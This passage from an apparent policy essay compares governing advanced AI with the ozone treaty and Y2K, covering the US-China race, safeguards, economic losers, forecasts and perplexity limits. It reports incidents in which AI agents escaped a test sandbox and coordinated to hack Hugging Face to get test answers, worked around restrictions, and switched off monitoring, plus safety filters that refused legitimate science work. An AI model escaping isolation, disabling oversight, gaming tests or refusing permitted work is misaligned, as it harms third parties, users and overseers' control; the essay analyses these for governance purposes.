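Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A partial slowdown would gain no more time than a complete stop. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers continued as before, the Chinese would catch up after twelve months instead of six, but the Americans would have made six months' worth of progress in the meantime. Either way, AI progress would be delayed by at most six months. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on safety, so he needs China to slow down as well.

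This calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, which is doubtful. A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. People often cite it as a reason the United States could not hold back the spread of advanced AI, because it helps followers keep up cheaply. But if Chinese developers rely on it heavily, they would have less to copy during an American slowdown, which would therefore gain more than six months.

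The fear of losing the race may be exaggerated. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear which abilities would count as a lead, or how a small advantage would turn into military domination. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI that powerful. If both governments came to believe that the winner might lose control of what it had built, winning would look much less attractive, and both would have an interest in restraint.

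In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. This small step resembles the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs but came two and a half years before a treaty that did. Amodei suggests a similar progression for AI, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and limiting recursive self-improvement harder still.

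China joined the ozone treaty only after other members had promised money and technology. Amodei, by contrast, wants the United States to seek China's cooperation while keeping its export controls on chips. He may have good security reasons for this, but it gives China less to gain from agreeing. Scher and colleagues are closer to the ozone model. They would reward members with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, where necessary, put pressure on others with economic sanctions. Hausenloy and colleagues would share the benefits of their single laboratory among all members.

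Other countries also have some influence. Aguirre wants every government to bar companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements, much like the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members. Such a ban would not need Trump's approval. But a country that banned a leading AI model could lose more than one that banned CFC refrigerators, because refrigerators without CFCs were available to buy instead.

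### Copies and cheaper training

Concentration among developers may not last, either. Some companies, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download, copy and alter the model, and the developer can't take it back. When a chemical company closed a CFC plant, by contrast, it stopped adding to the supply. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small downloadable models, because users can customise them in ways that leave few safeguards. Such models include the kind of custom models that Sacks wants to spare from regulation.

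Training also gets cheaper as methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of chips needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years. At the 2025 price of an H100, their cost would fall from over $300 million to less than $12 million, which thousands of companies could afford. Frontier developers would have more capable models by then, but that would not remove the risk if the older ability was already dangerous.

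Hausenloy and colleagues saw this problem in 2023 and suggested lowering the limit on computing power over time. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training methods. Such research is much harder to police than a CFC factory, because a researcher can think of a better method without buying any chips. Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait, because both chips and knowledge spread. Waiting to act on CFCs made the damage worse but didn't make the producers harder to find.

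## The case that AI cannot follow it: no cheap substitute and many losers

Developers may accept the warning about AI and still find it too expensive to act on. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that joint action can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem. People who reject the comparison with ozone expect this to happen with AI. They think the Montreal Protocol solved an unusually simple problem, and GESDA partly agrees, crediting the treaty's success to clear stakes, accessible substitutes and a limited number of stakeholders. The sceptics argue that nothing could cheaply replace advanced AI and that many people would lose from limits on it.

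### Closer to climate change than to ozone

Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would lack the conditions that had helped the ozone treaty. With CFCs, a few large producers expected to gain from the rules, while many industries shared the costs. With climate change, they wrote, the costs would be concentrated and the benefits spread widely. Companies with a lot to lose lobby hard, and people who each gain a little usually don't.

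CFCs were a small part of their makers' business, but a frontier AI developer that gave up frontier models would have little left to sell, like an oil company that gave up oil.

Even under the ozone treaty, a small group could cause long delays. Methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, also destroys ozone. American growers of strawberries and other crops insisted they needed it, and the treaty's members allowed exemptions where a ban would significantly disrupt a market. The exemptions delayed its phase-out by several years, although farmers then replaced the gas fairly easily. AI companies have far more money and influence than strawberry growers.

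*Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence*, an article from the research organisation Resources for the Future, compares AI to "climate change on steroids". Both dangers are global and perhaps irreversible, but some experts expect an AI catastrophe within years, while the greatest climate risks are at least decades away. Governments have had roughly three decades of practice with this kind of risk, according to *What AI governance can learn from climate*, but the record on climate is discouraging. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) mentions the collapse of the Kyoto Protocol in 2012 and the "meager achievements" of the Paris Agreement.

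*Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that AI is the harder of the two. It ranks outcomes for two rivals and for humanity from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | Rival A | Rival B | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both rivals defect and each get a payoff of 2. In the corresponding game for climate change, cooperation gives each rival a payoff of 4 in the long run, so neither has a reason to cheat.

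This is too optimistic about climate change, because governments also care about the short run, when each country gains by letting others cut emissions. It may also be too pessimistic about AI, because a defector gets the payoff of 4 only if it can control the AI it builds.

Climate policy has one clear advantage over AI policy because good substitutes for fossil fuels now exist. China makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*. The post says this is a large part of why some of the worst warming scenarios have been dropped. Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) even recommends the ozone phase-out as a model for ending the use of coal, oil and gas. A household gets the same electricity from a solar panel as from a coal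 plant, but it is harder to say what would do the job of an AI system that people can't control.

### The same models with stronger safeguards

A refrigerator needs a fluid that evaporates at the right temperature, but the fluid doesn't have to contain chlorine. Chemists could remove the harmful part of CFCs and keep the useful part. The useful and harmful parts of AI are harder to separate. Customers pay for systems that finish long tasks without supervision and find solutions that people would miss, and the same abilities would make a system hard to control.

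The most obvious substitute for an unguarded model is the same model with safeguards. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request and send those about hacking, biology or chemistry, along with suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general method of getting past the safeguards and found none, though Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress in a brief test.

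Most users would have noticed little difference, but scientists noticed a large one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, a company that tests models. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.1 to 74.9 percent, but its score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent, moving it from second place to 94th.

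The safeguards also made the model less competitive on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 was one percentage point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the tasks it completed itself, and two points behind when the testers included the tasks that Opus 4.8 had taken over. The safeguards also reduced users' privacy, because Anthropic kept their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to do its verified evaluation because it did not want to hand over its secret questions.

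In August, better classifiers cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 could now explain a patient's lab results, but it was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with the earlier safeguards because waiting for better ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

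One safeguard was unpopular for a different reason. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had secretly limited how well Fable 5 could help with AI research, and gave up the secrecy after a backlash that began within hours of the launch. Such a limit has more to do with human control of AI than a biology filter does, because models could speed up the development of their successors by helping with AI research.

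Most of these safeguards prevent people from misusing a model but do not make the model itself more obedient. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, though Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to selected organisations with fewer restrictions. Anthropic expected both to misbehave about equally often. To prevent loss of control, a developer would have to watch what the model does, limit what it can reach, or train it to behave differently. Watching can be expensive. If three copies of an older, more trusted model checked every step, and each check cost as much as the step itself, the work would cost four times as much.

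Some researchers are more optimistic. *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, a 2026 blog post, quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely. Five years earlier, he thought the problem needed a deep new insight. He now thinks about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of it. If he is right, a substitute is within reach, and the main obstacle is, as the post argues, political will. But 40 easy measures may still be expensive together. If each added just 1 percent to the cost of running a model, the total would rise by at least 40 percent, and a customer who could not see the benefit would choose a cheaper competitor.

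A chemist can show that a refrigerant contains no chlorine, but no comparable test exists for whether a very capable model will stay under control.

### Narrower tools and slower development

A program that only predicts how proteins behave cannot be used to break into a bank. Narrow tools like this could replace general models in many jobs, but society would give up some capability. Anthropic's tests suggest that this loss is growing. In one test, general models of the Mythos class beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which matters for gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained the general models for this task. Anthropic sells general models, so it has an interest in this result.

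Mythos 5 also spent over a week designing and training a small program to recognise cells that do the same job in different animal species. The program outperformed one recently published in *Science* that was 100 times larger. So a narrow tool can still be the best one available, but a general model built this one. A few closely guarded general models might make narrow tools for everyone else. People would still have to control the general models, but far fewer organisations would be running them.

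Slower development would give developers more time to make the product safe, but it would not replace the product, and how much a developer loses by slowing down depends on who else does. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that when Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, it also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety work. At the $400,000 a year that Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs, their salaries alone would come to at least $40 million a year. Anthropic loses more by going without the progress these employees would otherwise have made.

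Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. This counts against the idea that investors must lose from any slowdown, but a six-week delay is short, and the shares may have risen for other reasons.

Anthropic lost more from a longer delay. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first version of Claude for about six months, which he thinks had "real commercial consequences". OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and took the lead. An Anthropic report, as summarised by Fudan University, similarly concludes that a developer that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer.

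If everyone slowed down together, the economic cost might be modest. In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei described the choice as one between 10 percent annual economic growth and 9 percent with insurance against the risks. An economy that grows by 10 percent a year is 2.6 times as large after ten years. At 9 percent, it reaches the same size about a year later. That delay would be a small sacrifice to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but both growth rates are guesses, and some people would die waiting for medicines that faster development would have produced in time.

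### Keeping people in decisions

The last candidate is for people to keep making decisions that AI could make, but that is slower. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change throughout a program of 50 million lines in one day. By hand, it would have taken a whole team over two months, or about 40 working days. If checking the work properly took the team half as long as doing it, the job would take 21 days, and a competitor that skipped the checking would be about 20 times faster.

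Nobody can judge a change to 50 million lines in minutes, so if a company asked one person to approve the finished work that quickly, the approval would be a formality. The person may not improve the result either. In Anthropic's tests of protein design, Mythos 5 worked without human help and matched or beat skilled people using the same kind of tools. If such results become common, the main reason to involve people will be to keep decisions answerable to them, and a company's customers may not pay extra for that.

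Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition will push people out of decisions even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. As AI gets better at choosing investments and managing supplies, they expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand over control. Companies will also stop training people for work they expect to automate, which makes it harder to go back. During Y2K, staff at Russian and Ukrainian power stations could run the equipment by hand, but a company can't fall back on manual work if it no longer employs anyone who knows how to do it.

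Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy and the state serve people partly because both depend on them. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments have a reason to listen to citizens because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, people would lose much of their influence as workers and consumers, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to respect their votes. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

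No single company would stop this, because each gains by continuing. Suppose 1,000 companies can each save $10 million a year by handing their decisions to AI. Each handover also does $20 million of harm by weakening people's control over the economy, and all 1,000 companies share that harm equally. Each company saves $10 million and suffers only $20,000 of the harm it causes, so it goes ahead. If they all do, each saves $10 million but bears $20 million of harm.

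Most owners of computer systems with the Y2K bug would themselves have suffered if they had neglected to fix it. Some businesses, such as small electricity suppliers, were exceptions because their failure would mainly have hurt their customers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, almost every organisation that hands decisions to AI is like those suppliers, because the harm would fall mainly on others. The organisation would also see no sign of the harm in its own results, because the handover can be a complete success for the organisation and still reduce people's control over society.

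This argument is about incentives, and nobody has yet measured how much control people are losing. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Companies also suffer from their own bad decisions, so they have a selfish reason to keep some oversight. The argument is strongest where AI makes better decisions than people do, because a company then has no such reason to keep a person involved.

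### Who would lose from limits

The sums at stake are far larger than they were for CFCs. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The world market for CFCs in the 1980s was worth about $3 billion a year, or perhaps $8 billion in today's money, so that one share sale raised about ten times a year's CFC sales. OpenAI's reported valuation was about $1.4 trillion. According to Resources, the chip designer Nvidia is worth over $5 trillion, and investors are betting hundreds of billions of dollars on future profits from AI. Investors at these prices are counting on rapid growth, so strict limits could hurt them even if current sales did not fall.

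Data centre builders and power companies would also lose business if AI developers needed fewer data centres. *Governing the unprecedented* cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will use around 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030.

Armed forces would also resist. When Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government refused any restrictions. The table compares the main losers with their closest counterparts in the ozone case.

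| Who would lose | What limits on AI could cost them | Closest counterpart with CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and their investors | Most of the growth they expect | DuPont, which earned 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs |
| Chip makers and builders of data centres | Orders for ever larger training runs | None of similar size |
| Users | Faster work and perhaps earlier cures | Drivers and refrigerator owners, who paid more for the same cooling |
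| Armed forces | Abilities that their rivals might acquire | None of similar importance |
| Countries that are behind | A chance to catch up, if the limits also bind them | Developing countries, which got ten extra years and a fund |

With limits on AI, a few very rich companies would lose a great deal, as in climate policy, and a very large number of users would each lose something, as with CFCs. But a driver in 1995 who paid more for car air conditioning still had it, whereas a biologist without access to the best model may not make a discovery at all. Anthropic says Mythos 5 made parts of the company's own drug design work about ten times faster.

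The sceptics tend to leave out the people who would gain from limits. *Resources* warns that AI could put tens of millions of people out of work, and those people would benefit from a slower pace. *Is AI safety the new climate change?* reports that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in September 2025, up from 37 percent in 2021. Local opposition has halted or delayed roughly $156 billion of investment in American data centres. So people who each have a modest stake can sometimes defeat a rich industry, though many of them were objecting to construction near their homes, which has little to do with whether AI escapes human control.

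### Whether rules could change the costs

The reader who disagreed with Dlal about the Montreal Protocol wrote that replacing CFCs had been "very easy", but in 1986 most substitutes were neither cheap nor ready. So the lack of a cheap substitute for uncontrolled AI today does not prove there will never be one. The rapid improvement of Fable 5's biology filter is a small example of a safeguard becoming less burdensome once a company has to live with it. But chemists in 1986 already knew which compounds to work on and how to test them. AI developers have good candidate methods for preventing misuse, but much less certain ones for controlling systems more capable than people.

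Rules could also create demand for safer AI systems, as they did for CFC substitutes. By 1991 DuPont had invested in the new compounds and was urging the US government to speed up the phase-out. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between environmentalists and companies that expect to profit "the green and the greedy", and recommend looking for more of them. Something similar could happen with AI under the kind of law Amodei wants, which would block developers from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. The developer with the best safeguards would then have an advantage over its competitors.

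This is a good reply for safeguards and human oversight, because a company that must add safeguards or have people check important decisions loses nothing to its rivals if they must do the same. However, the rule has to cover foreign competitors too, and inspectors must be able to tell a real check from a formality.

Compensation is a weaker answer than it appears, because most current proposals would help people who lose from AI but do nothing for people who lose from limits on AI. Resources suggests taxing the output of AI models and paying the money into a permanent public fund, like those that Alaska and Norway built from oil revenue. It also recommends insurance for workers whose wages fall. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for a public fund. Such a fund would even give the public a stake in faster growth.

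The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws on Europe's carbon market, in which governments cap total emissions and companies trade permits to pollute. Governments issued too many permits at first and prices crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. In a similar scheme for AI, governments could auction permits and spend the proceeds on AI infrastructure and auditors in emerging economies. That could give countries that are behind a reason to join, as the Multilateral Fund did for ozone. But trading works for carbon because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. A developer that sells its permit and builds nothing does not offset the harm if another developer builds a system that escapes control.

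No fund could fully compensate investors for limits on AI. If those limits cut Nvidia's value by a tenth, its shareholders would lose $500 billion, more than 200 times what rich countries had paid into the Multilateral Fund by 2007. Governments don't owe shareholders such compensation, and Congress taxed CFC producers instead of paying them, but shareholders who expect to lose that much will spend heavily to prevent it. Armed forces are even harder to compensate, because they want assurance that their rivals are not building what they have given up, and only inspections that both sides trusted could provide it.

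## Whether AI will offer a deadline or a visible sign

Safeguards, inspections and compensation take time to arrange, so a great deal depends on whether people know how much time they have. Y2K had a deadline known to the second, which helped managers get money for repairs. Ozone depletion had a hole that scientists could measure and the public could picture. AI would need a similar deadline or visible sign to follow the same path, because companies and governments can accept a warning for years without acting on it. The sceptics' points about cost are also stronger without one, since people who face a large bill and no deadline usually put off paying.

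### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

The closest thing AI has to a deadline is a set of widely varying forecasts. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models AI progress. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

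In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel hosted in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an explosion of progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and notes that there are many sceptics.

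Past forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd had been more bullish than most, but even he predicted that models would score only 32 percent on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

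Specialists can also be surprised within months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had given this less than a 4 percent chance, even with the settings of the team's most bullish member.

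### Why a range of dates is not a deadline

A company repairing its computers in 1997 could count back from 31 December 1999 to work out when testing had to start. Forecasts for AI differ too much to give governments such a date. A government that accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast needs safeguards within about a year, while one that prefers Erdil's median has until about 2040.

This is still a good reason to hurry. Even Erdil's estimate implies a one in five chance of superhuman AI within about two years, and a company that saw the same chance of Y2K breaking its payroll program would have fixed it. But when forecasts span a range, anyone who would rather wait can cite a respectable forecaster. AI has no fixed deadline like the first week of January 2000, so no manager or minister has to fear being blamed for missing one.

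The Y2K date also stayed the same whatever people did, whereas an AI forecast depends on how fast developers choose to go. If they slow down and the date passes without the predicted advance, critics can say the forecasters were wrong. People may also disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone. It might match the best mathematicians years before it matches the best surgeons, and people could dispute what counts as "every field".

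Forecasts would work more like a deadline if governments tied decisions to them in advance. For example, governments could agree that certain safeguards must be ready by the earliest date that a panel of forecasters considers at least 10 percent likely. The date would still move, but officials could plan backward from it.

### The incidents of 2026

AI has already produced visible signs of trouble. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she reports that 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity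 test.

OpenAI responded by isolating its tests more strictly and adding monitoring. Less than eight weeks after the announcement, Amodei cited the attack in calling for a slower pace, and the White House accord followed in the same month. But competition continued. In early September, Lovely (2026), in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, discussed a report that OpenAI had trained its Astra model with a technique developers had previously avoided, which made the model more capable but harder to understand.

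California's attorney general began an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The state wants the company to change its practices, give up profits from them and pay $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be only $400,000, though the court could count many more.

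Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The same month, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. California then cited this in its lawsuit.

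These incidents are weaker signs than the ozone hole. The hole came back every spring, and anyone with the right instrument could measure it. An AI incident happens once, and the developer then fixes the particular weakness, leaving nothing for others to measure. Outsiders also depend on the developer to tell them about it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 occasions on which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the state accuses the company of refusing to give details of the rest.

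For AI incidents to serve as a visible sign, as the ozone hole did, a public register would have to record them under the same rules for every developer, and outside investigators would need a right to the records. A rising count could then show a trend, provided it was adjusted for how much developers were using their agents. A company that ran ten times as many agents would probably have more incidents even if each agent behaved better.

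### Would a smaller accident be enough?

An optimist can argue that the world does not need a deadline, because a frightening but survivable accident will prompt action in time. The events of 2026 give this some support. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that many people became far more alarmed as details of the Hugging Face attack came out, and that this fed an existing debate about slowing down. The heads of the leading companies publicly agreed on the danger within two months, whereas governments took 28 months to sign a treaty after scientists reported the ozone hole.

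But so far the attack has led to statements, voluntary checks and a lawsuit, and not to a binding limit on anyone's training. An accident that does little damage can also reassure people. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, and someone could reasonably conclude that the system of tests, reports and repairs had worked. Others see a developer that failed to notice hundreds of agents cooperating. The cause of the ozone hole was also unclear until aircraft found chlorine monoxide inside it. No comparable measurement can yet establish whether agents that cheat on a test would also resist human control when more was at stake.

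Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. One reason to take this seriously is that better models may leave fewer warning signs, whereas ozone loss did not become harder to detect as it got worse. California's complaint cites OpenAI research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects models to get better at recognising when people are testing them. If so, a period without incidents could mean either that models had become safer or that people had stopped noticing the problems.

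CFCs caused damage over decades, so governments could spend years arguing about the ozone hole and still prevent most of the harm. If Christiano is right about AI, there may be less than a year between a frightening accident and an uncontrollable one.

An accident is more useful to people who already have a plan. Countries that favoured controls on CFCs had proposed them by 1984, the year before scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, and research on chlorine in the stratosphere was already a decade old. For AI, the equivalent would be a draft agreement, trained inspectors and a prior decision about which kinds of incident would bring the agreement into force. Without those, governments might spend the months after an accident deciding what it meant.

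### Losing control without an event

If people lose control by handing over decisions one at a time, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, there may be no accident. A newspaper can report that AI agents broke into a company, but it is hard to name the day when a bank's staff could no longer overrule its software.

Routine measurements kept over many years could take the place of a visible event. British scientists could detect the ozone hole only because they had recorded ozone at Halley Bay for decades, mostly without knowing that the figures would matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers track three things: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures for all three. They would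 be more useful if rival developers used the same definitions and outsiders checked the figures.

Most handovers will happen outside AI companies, where other measurements would be needed. A company can easily count how often staff overrule an AI system, but a low number could mean either that the system is good or that nobody is really checking. To find out which, the company could plant known errors and record how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 90 out of 100 one year and 40 the next, their approval would have become much closer to a formality. Hospitals, banks and power companies could also hold drills in which staff work without AI for a day, and report how much of the normal work they managed. For a whole country, labour's share of national income already shows roughly how much the economy depends on people, though it would probably change late and be affected by several other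 things.

Even with good figures, there would be no natural threshold for danger, because nobody knows what share of decisions a society can hand over to AI before it can't take them back.

### Capability thresholds

A rule can set a deadline for a problem that has no natural one. The Montreal Protocol's first cut to CFCs was due in July 1993, a date that mattered only because the protocol set it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed something similar on a larger scale, a delay of superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

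Developers' own rules mostly require extra precautions when a model gains a dangerous capability, instead of on a set date. One of Anthropic's thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses it when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. When Anthropic filed to sell shares, it said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had probably already crossed it.

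If she is right, one of the most important thresholds in AI policy was crossed without any event visible to outsiders. METR's best estimate was a doubling, but its staff would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so the threshold is near the middle of the plausible range. The public version of the report also omits most of the evidence that its authors found most informative.

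Cotra calculates that a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which doesn't sound frightening either, implies a much larger speedup in the research itself. AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual pace, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes experiments as well as researchers' ideas, and if the two matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of the speedup in methods. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so she puts the figure at around ten times today. Her assumptions are simple, but Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about twelve when asked.

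A threshold would work like the Y2K date only if it had a test that gives the same result whoever runs it, an outside body that announces the result, and a consequence fixed beforehand. A developer that measures its own progress and decides how to respond can always find reasons to wait for better data.

### Limits measured by perplexity

In November Pachocki suggested a line that would be easier to measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman then took up perplexity as a possible basis for the limits they proposed at the end of the month.

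Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible token. Testers then look at the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that it gave to the N tokens which really came next in a text it had not seen:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model gave one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

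Pachocki expects major new capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to pass certain limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

Pretraining loss somewhat resembles the ozone record in that it is one number, measured repeatedly on the same material. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards. At the old rate, a developer would take 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate, it would take about seven weeks, which is little time to prepare for capabilities that nobody can name in advance.

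Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that perplexity makes a poor limit by itself. It covers only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. It is also easy to manipulate, and limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. He also notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same score after the first stage but reached 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability.

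OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores although they were almost three years apart, so a perplexity limit set in 2023 would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If this also holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of improvement.

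Comparing companies is hard because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −100 for both. The company that splits the passage into 100 tokens reports a log-perplexity of 1.0, and the one that splits it into 140 reports 0.71. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Testers can correct for this by dividing by the number of letters instead of the number of tokens.

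Deliberate cheating would be harder to correct. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives words containing Z zero probability. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better methods under the limit, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. They still support the proposal because they think a flawed standard could be improved and would provide some extra time.

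Perplexity could serve as a visible sign, as the ozone hole did, only if an independent body held the test text and inspected how developers trained their models, and a second limit covered reinforcement learning. People would also need to understand how perplexity relates to harm. By 1985 scientists could explain what less ozone would do to human skin, but as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

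### Waiting periods and late starts

A waiting period comes closest to setting a fixed date. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

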